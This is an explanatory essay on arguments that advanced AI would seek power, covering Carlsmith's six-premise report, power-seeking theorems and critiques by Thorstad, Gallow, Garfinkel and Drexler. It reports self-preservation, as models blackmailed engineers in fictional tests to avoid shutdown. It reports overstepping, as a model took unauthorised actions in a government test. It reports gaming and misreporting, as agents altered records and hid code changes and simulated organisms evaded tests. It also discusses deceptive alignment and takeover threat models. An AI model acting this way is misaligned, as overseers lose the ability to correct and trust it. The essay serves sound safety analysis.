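In the lobby example, ten harmless end states are enough to reverse the result. The robot now chooses among thirteen end states, and ten of them are in Dreamland:

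| Harmless choice | POWER | Share of permutations that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/2 | 1/4, or 25% |
| Dreamland, if its ten states all have different rewards | 10/11 | 10/13, or about 77% |
| Dreamland, if its ten states all have the same reward | 1/2 | 1/4, or 25% |

Thorstad argues that the example leaves a defender with two bad choices. If agents would go to Dreamland, developers can solve the problem by building a Dreamland. If agents would see that counting sheep in ten places is much the same as counting them in one, we can't predict much about what they will do from the number of states, and the original conclusion about shutdown loses its support.

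A defender can accept that the agent would treat all the sheep alike and still expect it to stay out of Dreamland. An agent with a goal such as making steel or curing a disease would prefer some futures in the outside world to others, but would be indifferent among those in Dreamland. This reply is reasonable, but it replaces the counting of states with a claim about what trained systems will care about.

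Thorstad's last objection is that permutations are "motivationally inert": they don't affect what an agent wants. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 permutations give a crime the highest value, up from one of two. He is no more likely to commit a crime, because the number of available crimes played no part in forming his values.

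This is a strong objection to treating the share of permutations as a probability. The best answer is to explain how training could favour power-seeking goals. Ngo and his co-authors attempted this in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), arguing that a system that behaved well only to avoid penalties would still earn high rewards, and that these rewards would reinforce the misaligned goal behind its good behaviour. Thorstad also relies on a claim about training: he expects even imperfect moral learning to make a superintelligent system prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity. The theorems can't show which of them is right.

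### Gallow on random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad rejects. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, draws its desires at random, and asks what it would probably do. In a single choice between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, so it has no bias towards gathering resources or surviving.

Gallow does find that Sia is biased towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its current desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. The first bias can be small. In one illustration with three options, the probabilities of Sia choosing each are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

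The bias towards later choices closely resembles Turner's result. Suppose Sia can take one prize today or wait and choose from three others tomorrow. It should take today's prize only if it prefers that prize to the other three, which happens one time in four, as with the robot in the lobby.

However, Gallow denies that this is a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Roulette can lead to many more choices, so Sia will tend to play, despite a one in six chance of death each time. Killing everyone might leave Sia with fewer choices, because other agents create new decisions for it to make.

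Gallow also separates what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Bostrom's argument depends on Sia pursuing power, so it has to account for drawbacks like these.

### Tarsney on absolute power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the instrumental convergence thesis against Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He measures power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery gives the probability of each possible outcome. He then compares four ways in which one position can offer a wider range than another:

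| How the stronger position compares | What an agent with random goals does |
|---|---|
| It offers every lottery the weaker one does, and others | Is more likely to choose it |
| It extends the weaker one's range in every direction | Is almost certain to choose it |
| It offers a relabelled copy of the weaker one's range, and more | Is at least as likely to choose it |
| It extends a relabelled copy in every direction | Is more likely to choose it |

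The first two comparisons avoid much of the trouble with counting. If a robot that stays on can still shut itself down later with the same result, staying on is at least as good for every goal. This is true even if the robot's developers didn't pick its goal at random.

Tarsney acknowledges that such clear comparisons are rare, because most real choices close off some possibilities. An agent may still accept a risk to gain power. If shutdown is worth 0.5 to it and staying on is worth 0.9, it should resist shutdown as long as the chance that resisting leaves it with nothing is below about 44 per cent. If staying on is worth only 0.51, the limit falls to about 2 per cent, so Gallow's point about the downsides still matters.

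Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally is certain to get an outcome it likes in the first position, but has only a 5/6 chance in the second. An agent that likes only one outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it in the first position and a 1/2 chance in the second, so neither position is more powerful for both agents.

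These complications matter less when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. An agent with almost any goal would find such power attractive, unless it can already expect a very good result or would have to give up too much in the attempt. Tarsney adds that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should worry people. In a multipolar world, where no agent can hope for absolute power and seeking it is risky, he thinks we may learn little from instrumental convergence.

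This is awkward for arguments that no longer assume a sudden jump in AI capabilities, because the theorems are most informative about a single system that could take over the world, as in Bostrom's account, and least informative about Christiano's world of many competing systems. A defender of these arguments can reply that the competing systems might have near-absolute power if they acted together. But the theorems describe the choices of one agent, and whether it would gain by joining a revolt depends on what the other systems do.

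## Carlsmith's 2021 report: six premises and no assumption about take-off

The power-seeking theorems are most informative about a single agent that might gain near-absolute power. In April 2021 Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a report with an argument that doesn't need such an agent. He asked whether AI systems, acting separately or together, might permanently take power from people by 2070. He chose that date because he and many of his readers could expect to live until then, but most of the argument would work for any other date.

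Carlsmith thought his analysis was closest to Ngo's. He gave more attention than Ngo to why anyone would build AI agents and why anyone would use one they had reason to distrust. He also concentrated on power-seeking instead of misalignment in general. Suppose a misaligned system runs an electricity grid and cuts off one of two towns during storms. This could do a lot of harm, but engineers can replace the system because it doesn't resist. If it also hacked into other computers to get more processing power, or resisted being replaced, the engineers would face an active opponent, unlike people cleaning up nuclear contamination, which is hard to remove but doesn't try to spread.

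### What counts as a dangerous system

Carlsmith calls the systems he is worried about APS systems, after three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: its model is good enough to show what it could do with more power over people. It could work out what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off about as well as a person could.

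AlphaGo has only the second property. It plans its moves, but winning at Go brings little power, and its model of the world covers only the game. A language model that writes a business plan on request isn't necessarily planning in this sense, because it may not be choosing its words to make the business succeed.

An APS system needn't be superintelligent or have abilities as broad as a person's. A program that was extremely good at hacking and at copying itself might qualify even if it could do few other jobs. Several smaller programs could also form one APS system.

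Carlsmith counts these systems as planners if people can predict what they will do by treating them that way. Someone who books a flight, checks when it leaves and packs the night before is planning in this sense, whatever happens in their brain. He deliberately avoids describing the systems as maximising a utility function. He also doesn't assume that they contain an explicit statement of their objectives, that those objectives are simple or long-term, or that the systems can modify themselves.

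This gets around Ngo's problem that almost any behaviour, even a stone's, maximises some utility function. But Carlsmith acknowledges that with a loose definition, one step of an argument might use a weak idea of planning and a later step a stronger one. Ngo was least confident that AIs would have large-scale goals. Carlsmith's definition doesn't require them, so it is easier to believe that people will build APS systems. However, a system whose objective ends today has little reason to behave well for years while it waits for a chance to seize power. How far ahead these systems look therefore matters again when he argues that they will seek power successfully.

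### The premises

The argument runs as follows. By 2070:

1. People will be able to build APS systems at a cost they can afford.
2. They will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that have practical PS-alignment, meaning that they never seek power in unintended ways on the inputs they actually meet once deployed, than to build ones that lack it but still look attractive to use.
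4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, such as more than a trillion dollars' worth between them.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. This loss of power will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise is conditional on the earlier ones. Someone who expects alignment to be easy should therefore judge the fourth premise as if alignment had turned out to be hard, to avoid counting the same doubt twice. The premises don't cover every way that AI could take power. Carlsmith mentions that researchers might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or that one might escape before anyone decided to use it.

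The fourth and fifth premises are about the combined effect of all misaligned systems. A hundred systems that each did $10 billion in damage would reach the trillion-dollar mark, just as one very destructive system would.

### Losing power to one system or many

Carlsmith distinguishes between fast take-off, discontinuous take-off, concentrated take-off, an intelligence explosion and recursive self-improvement, and he assumes none of them. He accepts that they could affect the risk, but thinks people could lose power without any of them. By analogy, chimpanzees have no say in how people run the world, even though no single person or institution rules it.

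Carlsmith thinks people would be in a precarious position if nearly all of the most capable APS systems were seeking power in unintended ways and those systems were responsible for most scientific, technological and economic growth. Neither condition requires one system to be ahead of the others.

The comparison with chimpanzees also suggests that AI systems might push people aside without joining together in a revolt. Humans never had to agree on a plan against chimpanzees. They cleared forests for their own separate reasons, often while competing with one another.

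Without a single dominant system, however, the misalignment has to be widespread, because one misaligned system among many comparable ones would face people, other misaligned systems and whatever AI people had managed to align. Carlsmith also warns against assuming that a system better than people can do anything physically possible. His argument is therefore most convincing if developers share a problem, such as a training method that gives many of their systems bad objectives.

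### Why people would build agents

The second premise covers incentives other than customer demand. In Carlsmith's example, if flammable wood is the cheapest way to make a table, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. Similarly, developers might build APS systems because they want systems that plan, because their methods make such systems cheapest to produce, or because they can't easily prevent planning from developing.

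He gives most weight to the first reason. Running a company, designing an experiment and winning a war all involve choosing actions by their likely results, often in situations too new for trial and error. People also need to understand the wider world to do them well. Even a system that only answers questions might benefit from planning which data to look for and which lines of reasoning to follow.

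Current techniques might also favour planners. If developers rely, as Ngo expected, on general systems that carry their skills over to new tasks, training planners may be the most efficient way to get those systems. Training on huge amounts of internet text makes it especially hard to keep a system ignorant of its own situation.

A system trained only to predict text might also learn to plan internally, without its developers knowing, if planning is a good way to solve many problems. It could also infer strategically important facts from information that looked harmless.

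Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that APS systems will not be uniquely useful, and writes that he would find it a substantial comfort if they weren't. Translation and protein classification don't seem to require planning or strategic awareness. People have often been wrong to assume that a machine would need the same abilities as a person to do the same job. For example, they might have expected a self-driving car to need a broad understanding of its surroundings, but the cars of 2021 managed with very little.

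### Drexler's services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a book-length report from Garfinkel's institute in Oxford, gave the fullest argument that people could do without powerful agents. Drexler proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services. A translation service, for instance, might contain more knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology than any person has, but it would use that knowledge only to translate the text it was given, and would have no further goal once it finished.

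The collection of AI services could become as capable as any single superintelligent agent, because it would include a service for developing new ones. AI would gradually take over the work of AI research, with some systems designing components and others testing or criticising them, and no system would have to rewrite itself. Drexler considered this the most direct route to an intelligence explosion, and it does not require a powerful agent. Carlsmith's argument is about powerful agents and does not assume an explosion.

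Drexler concluded that agents which modify themselves and pursue open-ended goals "offer no compelling value". The services could do anything such agents could, and people could test the components separately and use them to check one another's outputs. He accepted that competition might push people to let AI make split-second decisions in markets and on battlefields. He saw little pressure to hand over strategic decisions, because these are slower and have higher stakes, and people can evaluate advice before acting on it.

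He also used the orthogonality thesis to argue against instrumental convergence. If the thesis is true, a superintelligent system could have the goal of designing one bridge within an hour and a fixed budget, and would gain nothing from surviving into next week. The argument shows only that such systems are possible.

Drexler thought AI services could help criminals or make it easier to build a dangerous agent, which somebody would probably do unless others actively prevented it. Services might also interact so that the whole collection behaved like an agent. Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, called the ideas important in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) but was sceptical of many of the conclusions.

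Carlsmith took up the worry about collections with an example that Garfinkel had suggested. A company replaces its chief executive with four programs:

1. The first predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings.
2. The second generates plans that the first predicts will earn a lot.
3. The third predicts whether a panel of people would consider a plan legal and ethical.
4. The fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks for other systems.

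None of these programs has the goal of running a profitable, law-abiding company, but together they run one. Dividing an agent into services doesn't remove the agent, but it does give people more places to intervene, since a real panel could do the third program's job. Carlsmith expected competition to make intervening harder as the programs became faster and people slowed them down more.

The two reports conflict less than they seem to. Drexler mainly argued against agents that improve themselves and pursue goals without limit, and he counted stable agents with particular tasks among the services. Carlsmith's second premise requires only systems that plan and understand what power could do for them, which could include task-focused agents.

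By 2026 people were using such agents for real work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, subtitled the January issue of his newsletter "My agents are working. Are yours?" (Clark 2026, *Import AI 441*). In it, he also credited Drexler with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services rather than as one inscrutable independent agent.

The spread of agents supports Carlsmith's view of incentives. By 2023, Drexler himself thought that language models had made general agents easier to build than he had assumed, and that people would probably build them.

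However, most of today's agents still receive a task, work on it and stop, much as one of Drexler's services would. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* explains that he was objecting to picturing AI as a single agent, and never thought agents were impossible. The success of agents that do limited jobs hasn't refuted his more important claim, that nobody needs to give one system open-ended goals and lasting control.

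### Why people would use a system they distrust

Even if APS systems are hard to make safe, people may choose not to use unsafe ones, just as most people wouldn't fly if engineers couldn't stop aeroplanes from crashing. Carlsmith agrees with Garfinkel that a cleaning robot with bad enough objectives would never sell, and notes that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company about $20 billion directly. He therefore worries more about useful systems that pass their tests and seek power later than about systems that obviously misbehave.

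Developers might use such a system because they mistakenly believe it is safe. Tests can't cover everything it will meet in a changing world, and a system planning a treacherous turn would try to pass them. Developers might also use it when they know there is a risk, because others would suffer part of the harm.

Suppose a company expects to make 10 billion dollars from a system that has a 1 per cent chance of causing 5 trillion dollars in damage. If the company is worth 100 billion dollars and can lose no more than that, its expected loss is 1 billion, so it gains 9 billion on average by going ahead. Everyone else together loses 49 billion on average. Carbon emissions create a similar problem, though Carlsmith points out that an AI catastrophe could harm the people who caused it much more directly.

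The number of developers also matters. If each of twenty developers independently had a 95 per cent chance of holding back an unsafe system, the chance that all twenty would do so would be only about 36 per cent. Their decisions might not be independent, however, because a cheap and reliable method of alignment would help all of them.

Competition could also make each developer less careful than it would like to be. Safety work takes time away from building a more capable system, and when one company takes a shortcut, others face pressure to do the same. Carlsmith does not treat this as inevitable. Drug companies also gain from being first, but regulation and the threat of lawsuits keep them from abandoning safety. Whether AI developers face similar limits depends on laws and institutions, which an abstract model of a race leaves out.

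To show how strong the temptation might be, Carlsmith imagines that scientists engineer chimpanzees far more intelligent than people. They keep the chimpanzees in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimpanzees don't care about helping people, and would seize power if that got them more of what they like. But they can design vaccines, cure cancer and plan winning election campaigns. During a pandemic, many people would want to ask them for a vaccine. Politicians who refused their advice would lose to those who took it, and companies and armies would face the same choice. As people gave the chimpanzees more responsibility, some of the chimpanzees would probably get a chance to take power.

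The story illustrates why "just don't use it" might fail as a policy. It is not evidence that AI systems will be like the chimpanzees, because Carlsmith stipulates that the chimpanzees would seize power if they could. The third premise has to supply that part of the argument.

### Whether losing power would be a catastrophe

The sixth premise is less certain than it may seem, because people could lose power to AI systems that went on to create a good future. Carlsmith considers several reasons to hope they would.

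Carlsmith doubts that all sufficiently intelligent systems would come to want what is morally right. If people program a system to lose at chess, it won't start trying to win as it gets more intelligent, even once it understands what people mean by "right". The orthogonality thesis doesn't completely rule out intelligent systems coming to want what is right, since intelligence and goals might still be related in the systems people actually build.

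Intelligent agents might instead treat people well because cooperation benefits them. But this depends on how much each side can help or harm the other, and people who had lost all their power would have little to offer or threaten. A third possibility, which Carlsmith doesn't examine in depth, is that the AI systems would be conscious and happy, or share enough human values to make their future very valuable.

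The definition of an existential catastrophe also causes problems. Ord, whose definition Carlsmith broadly follows, counts any new kinds of moral agent that people create as part of "humanity". If AI systems were moral agents, they might fulfil humanity's potential after taking power from humans. It is also unclear when potential has been lost. AI rulers could always decide to create a wonderful future, however unlikely they were to do so, and in that sense the future would remain open. Carlsmith describes this difficulty but doesn't try to resolve it.

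People may also have no right to rule over machines that can suffer. Carlsmith agrees that AI systems might one day have just claims to political rights, and that sharing power with them may be right. He wants people to choose this knowingly, rather than have it forced on them by systems they failed to control.

That is a good reason to avoid losing control, but it concerns how the change comes about, while the sixth premise is about how valuable the future would be afterwards. An unjust takeover could still lead to a valuable future. To accept the premise, we also have to believe that the objectives training produces by mistake would probably lead to a much worse future than the one people would have chosen.

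### The 2025 restatement

Carlsmith later cut the report to less than half its length. The shorter version, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI", appeared in September 2025 in *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection from Oxford University Press. Thorstad, who criticised the power-seeking theorems, edited the collection with Greaves and Barrett.

The argument changed little. The conclusion, which Carlsmith (2023) quoted in the forum post *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, follows the same steps: people will probably be able to build powerful agents, will want to, may fail to align them, may use them anyway, and may then be unable to contain them. By then he had become more worried about the risk and used stronger language, writing that people were learning to build "something akin to a second advanced species", which is close to Ngo's phrase. In 2021 he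 had been more guarded about comparisons between species, pointing out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

Carlsmith had finished the shorter version by March 2023, so he did not write it in response to the agents that companies released between then and its publication in 2025.

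## The premise that alignment is difficult

Carlsmith's third premise is that building an APS system with practical PS-alignment will be much harder than building one that lacks it but still looks attractive to use. This would help explain why AI systems might seek power even when their developers are trying to prevent it.

The premise compares the difficulty of building a safe system with that of building an unsafe one that customers would still want, so it could be false even if alignment took enormous effort. Suppose a company needs ten years to build a safe system. If an unsafe one that customers wanted took only two years, the company would be strongly tempted to stop there. If the unsafe one took nine years, because most unsafe systems misbehave too obviously to sell, the company would lose little by spending one more year to build the safe one.

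### What practical alignment requires

Carlsmith calls unintended behaviour misaligned only when it results from a problem with a system's objectives. A trading program that secretly moves its owner's money into its own account is misaligned, even though it may be very competent, whereas one that loses money because it misjudged a share price is just incompetent.

A system has full PS-alignment if no physically possible input would lead it to seek power in this way. It has practical PS-alignment if none of the inputs it will in fact receive would do so. For example, a program might run a warehouse from a computer with no internet connection. It does its job, but if it ever found a connection, it would copy itself to other machines so that nobody could switch it off. As long as the computer stays offline, the program has practical but not full PS-alignment. If a technician connects the computer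 to install an update, the program loses practical PS-alignment too.

Developers can therefore make a system safe over a wider range of inputs or keep dangerous inputs away from it. The second approach gets harder as more people use the system. If one request in a million would lead it to seek power, the chance of at least one such request is about 1 per cent in 10,000 requests and 63 per cent in a million.

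Carlsmith's general reason for expecting a gap between the two tasks is that safety is an extra requirement, just as it is easier to build a plane that flies than one that flies safely in many conditions. Garfinkel accepted this in his 2021 answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, but added that some failures are much less natural than others. He gave the example of trousers that explode, which someone could make by filling the pockets with gunpowder but which no sensible way of making trousers would produce by accident. He thought it was an open question whether an AI that kills everyone is more like a plane crash or exploding trousers.

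The case for this premise depends largely on instrumental convergence. In Carlsmith's version, an APS system that plans in pursuit of a bad objective will, by default, seek power in at least some circumstances. He cites an early example in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight, but they learned to lock the blocks in place and to take the ramps before the seekers could use them. OpenAI wasn't trying to discourage this behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would survive training against it.

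Carlsmith also answers the objection that most people don't seek great power. He replies that most would still cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, so a system that has not sought power may not have had an easy way to get it.

### Controlling objectives

Developers usually shape a system's objectives with a proxy, something that normally accompanies what they want but can occur without it. In one case, developers rewarded an AI in a boat race for hitting green blocks along the course, and it drove in circles to keep hitting the same blocks. In another, people rated a simulated hand on how well it grasped an object, and it learned to look as if it was grasping the object without doing so.

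People can easily fix failures like these once they notice them. Carlsmith expects this to become harder because people want AI to find solutions they wouldn't think of themselves. They can't easily foresee how such a solution might satisfy the proxy without achieving the real goal. Human feedback may help, but it would have to work for behaviour that people don't fully understand, without giving the system a reason to manipulate the people judging it. It would also have to be cheap enough for developers to keep using it as their systems improved.

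As Hubinger and colleagues had argued in 2019, a system can learn the wrong goal even when it is trained on a perfect measure of the intended one, because developers mostly search for systems that score well and don't choose their objectives directly. Carlsmith mentions an experiment by Ackley and Littman in which simulated creatures evolved in a world where trees hid them from predators. The creatures became so attached to trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave them. Carlsmith considers it an open question how often AI training will go wrong in this way. Simple goals with quick rewards may be easier to learn than the intended one, but a sophisticated system might understand what its developers are selecting for and adopt that as its goal.

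Developers could also give systems only short-term objectives, so that the systems would gain nothing by waiting years for a chance to seize power. Carlsmith thinks this could help, partly because it may be easier to check how far ahead a system plans than exactly what its objectives are. But people will want AI to run factories and manage long experiments, and training on tasks with many steps tends to produce systems that plan further ahead.

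### Controlling capabilities and circumstances

A system skilled at cancer research but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy would be less dangerous than one good at all of them, and might be just as likely to find a cure. But generality is convenient, which is why people carry phones even though the torch and camera in a phone are worse than the best separate ones. A narrow system could still do great harm if it specialised in designing viruses.

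Systems that learn on the job can also acquire abilities that nobody tested. More importantly, competition encourages developers to keep making their best systems more capable, so an alignment method that works only on weak systems soon becomes obsolete. Developers might ask weaker, safe systems how to align stronger ones. If they got no good answer, they might build more capable systems and ask again, until they reached systems they could no longer align.

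Controlling a system's circumstances means limiting what it can do or changing its incentives. Carlsmith imagines hiring a contractor called Bob, who wants money. Bob does the work instead of stealing because he is paid for it, has no access to the company's bank account, and would risk punishment if he stole. These precautions would fail if Bob could break into the account without anyone noticing. People could use other AI systems to strengthen their defences, but the defences would have to improve as fast as the systems they were meant to contain.

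Carlsmith expects full PS-alignment to be very difficult. He is less sure about practical PS-alignment, because it depends on how all these tools work together, and he thinks some of them may work well. The third premise is about practical PS-alignment, so his uncertainty about it matters more than his confidence that full PS-alignment is difficult.

### What makes AI unlike other technology

Machine learning developers choose a network's size, its training data and a way of scoring it, then run experiments to find out what they have made, whereas engineers design a bridge part by part, using physical principles to predict how it will behave. Developers can sell a system without knowing how it works, so commercial pressure alone won't make them find out. Even a complete account of the mechanism might not let people predict an agent that considered options no person would think of.

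Unlike planes, AI systems may also undermine safety tests by behaving more safely during them than they otherwise would. Carlsmith describes simulated organisms that in effect did this. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop them from reproducing too quickly, so he tested each mutant separately and deleted any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it. When he varied the test at random, they evolved to reproduce faster only some of the time, so some still passed. None of this required planning, because Ofria's procedure selected organisms for passing his test, whether or not they reproduced slowly outside it.

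The last difficulty is how much harm a mistake could do. A plane crash does limited harm, but an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory keeps spreading. A facility storing a virus that could kill almost everyone should be able to withstand a nuclear attack, a standard nobody applies to bridges. Carlsmith thinks capable, power-seeking AI would be more like the virus. This raises the standard of reliability and leaves less room for trial and error, though it doesn't make an aligned system any harder to design.

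### Couch potatoes and fire exits

Garfinkel found Carlsmith's discussion of alignment the least convincing part of the report. He gave the third premise a 15 per cent chance of being true, while Carlsmith gave it 40 per cent. Garfinkel thought that describing systems in terms of "objectives" made the problem look harder than it was. A couch potato makes plans and understands what power could do for him, but mostly stays at home and plays video games. If we describe a similar machine as forcefully pursuing many objectives, building it sounds like strapping thousands of rockets to an object and balancing them so precisely that it stays still. Garfinkel doubted that real couch potatoes depended on such a balance.

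Carlsmith replied that an APS system also has to outperform people at something like science or military strategy, and that a couch potato with those abilities could gain much more power with much less effort. He admitted that some excellent scientists are couch potatoes in other respects, so it isn't hard to imagine making them better at science without making them more inclined to seek power.

Garfinkel also described a system that is misaligned but doesn't seek power. Its trainers penalise anything close to violence, in many different situations. They also penalise walking through doors marked "FIRE EXIT", but the training building has only one such door, so the system learns to avoid only that door. In a new building, it remains peaceful but sometimes walks through fire exits. Carlsmith agreed that ignoring a rule about doors gives a system no obvious reason to seek power. He thought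 objectives about outcomes were more likely than rules of conduct to provide such a reason, and that he should have been clearer about the difference.

Garfinkel uses another example to question how much the number of available options matters, which is what the power-seeking theorems measure. A toy car can start its engine or leave it off. Starting it makes a huge number of journeys possible, and finer control over speed would multiply them. But if its trainers penalise starting the engine, the car learns to leave it off just as easily with the finer control as without it.

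A system penalised for a behaviour in a few situations might still do it in others. Even so, Garfinkel thought that a system which had learned to avoid every kind of coercion would try to conquer the world only if it generalised extremely badly. Many systems between a helpful assistant and a competent conqueror would make clumsy attempts at conquest, and training could pass through all of them only if people kept rewarding terrible behaviour.

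Carlsmith worried more about deceptive alignment, in which a system with a bad objective still behaves well. A research system might come to value scientific knowledge above everything else and behave well only until its developers could no longer correct it. Rewarding its good behaviour would reinforce the bad objective. Garfinkel had partly anticipated this, since he thought planning might let a system develop dangerous ideas that people couldn't observe. Carlsmith conceded that deceptive alignment was a "pretty specific kind of story" and that he would feel much better if he knew it would never happen.

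Their disagreement is mostly about deception. If misaligned systems usually reveal their misalignment while they are still clumsy, Garfinkel is probably right, and an attractive system is likely to be a safe one. But if they can learn to hide their objectives before they do anything alarming, good behaviour in training is weak evidence of safety, and the premise becomes much more plausible.

Garfinkel and Carlsmith came closer to agreement about training systems specifically to avoid seeking power. Garfinkel pointed out that people reject some violent acts almost regardless of what they would gain, even though evolution often rewarded violence. By high estimates, people who passed on their genes may have committed an average of about 0.25 murders each. AI developers would virtually never reward killing, and could often reward a system for letting people switch it off. Carlsmith called the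 possibility of such training one of his main sources of optimism. But he noted that a system trained not to murder might find a close substitute, such as freezing people. He also noted that developers can't simply forbid everything that resembles power-seeking, since they want systems to survive and to learn useful things.

### How much misalignment is enough

The philosopher David Wallace, who also reviewed the report, suspected that people would have to understand the motives of APS systems to build them. If so, anyone who could build one would already know much of what they needed to align it. He also doubted that developers would use anything as crude as training data to teach AI its goals. The agents of 2026 are evidence against both views. Developers made them largely by training networks on data and, as Thorstad notes, researchers still find such systems difficult to interpret. Wallace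 could still be right about much more capable systems if present methods fail to produce them.

Thorstad, who thinks mild misalignment would be harmless, describes two kinds that could be dangerous. In "catastrophic underweighting", a system treats human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. In "rapid swamping", it values something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh human disempowerment.

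Thorstad thinks no known failure comes close to either. In one experiment, researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys in a simple game, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He expects systems trained on nearly every area of human knowledge to make fewer mistakes of this kind, much as people do when they gain experience.

A made-up example suggests why broad training might not be enough. Suppose a research system values each discovery at 1. If it values the loss of human control at −100, it is underweighting that loss, and gaining more than 100 extra discoveries would justify a takeover. If it values the loss at −1,000,000, it is harmless when seizing power would bring only 10,000 extra discoveries but dangerous when it would bring two million, even though its values haven't changed. Greater capability can therefore turn harmless values into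 a case of rapid swamping. This assumes that every discovery is worth the same to the system. If extra discoveries are worth less and less, or if the system refuses to seize power whatever the gain, it may remain safe however capable it becomes.

Taken literally, the third premise doesn't require anything this extreme. Carlsmith counts it as misaligned power-seeking when a robotic police officer pins down the wrong person but otherwise obeys instructions, even though this poses no threat to humanity. If most failures are like that, the premise could be true but do little to support the later steps of his argument.

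### Evidence from trained systems

In 2023 there was little direct evidence about power-seeking. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, reviewed the literature, collected examples and interviewed six researchers who worked on existential risk. Hadshar found strong evidence that systems exploit badly stated goals. For example, a health screening system from 2019 used the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were. It rated Black patients as healthier than they were, because unequal access to care had kept spending on them low.

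Hadshar found only a few examples of goal misgeneralisation, all from demonstrations, and no convincing case of an AI seeking power in the real world. A system that learns the wrong goal often performs badly. For example, one image classifier learned to treat a ruler in the picture as a sign of a malignant tumour, which would make it useless on more varied pictures. Few people would deploy such a system, so failures of this kind support Garfinkel's view more than Carlsmith's.

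By 2026, models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid shutdown. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of a British government test, the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people and organisations and that its testers had not authorised. Hadshar's finding about power-seeking is therefore out of date, but the third premise also depends on how hard such behaviour is to remove.

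Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, various kinds of extra training and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in three sets of fictional scenarios that gave it the opportunity. They measured the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

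| Extra training | How often the model misbehaved |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens in which an AI resists similar temptations | 15% |
| About the same amount, with the AI also explaining its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the same kind | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens in which an AI advises users about their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice worked even though it looked quite different from the test. Its quality mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and when the researchers left out this step, the rate rose to 19 per cent. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. These gains also lasted through later reinforcement learning, but this was a fairly easy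 test because that training rewarded harmless behaviour.

These results weaken the claim that alignment is much harder, at least for present systems. A small amount of carefully chosen text removed most of the bad behaviour, as Garfinkel might have predicted. But Kutasov and colleagues also show how a developer could produce a system that only looks safe. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In unfamiliar situations, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the broader training. A company that ran only the blackmail test would have seen little difference between the two models.

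Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards, and they warn that the methods may work less well on more capable models. They also found that training a model on scenarios close to the test did not reduce its misbehaviour in a separate automated audit, which supports Carlsmith's point that developers have little direct control over what their systems learn. The advice training did improve results in such an audit, so good generalisation is possible, but the researchers could not fully explain why some kinds of training work better than others. In later work, Anthropic ran other simulated deployments and found agents altering records and hiding a change to some code.

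Anthropic assessed its own models in August, and its *Risk Report* (2026) argued that they were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affected all their behaviour. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

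Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's report. It supports Carlsmith's claim that people understand these systems poorly, but it is weaker evidence of how hard they are to align, since a developer could align a system without being able to prove it. The review also gives little reason to expect the risk to stay low, because Carlsmith expected competition to erode the protection that limited capability provides.

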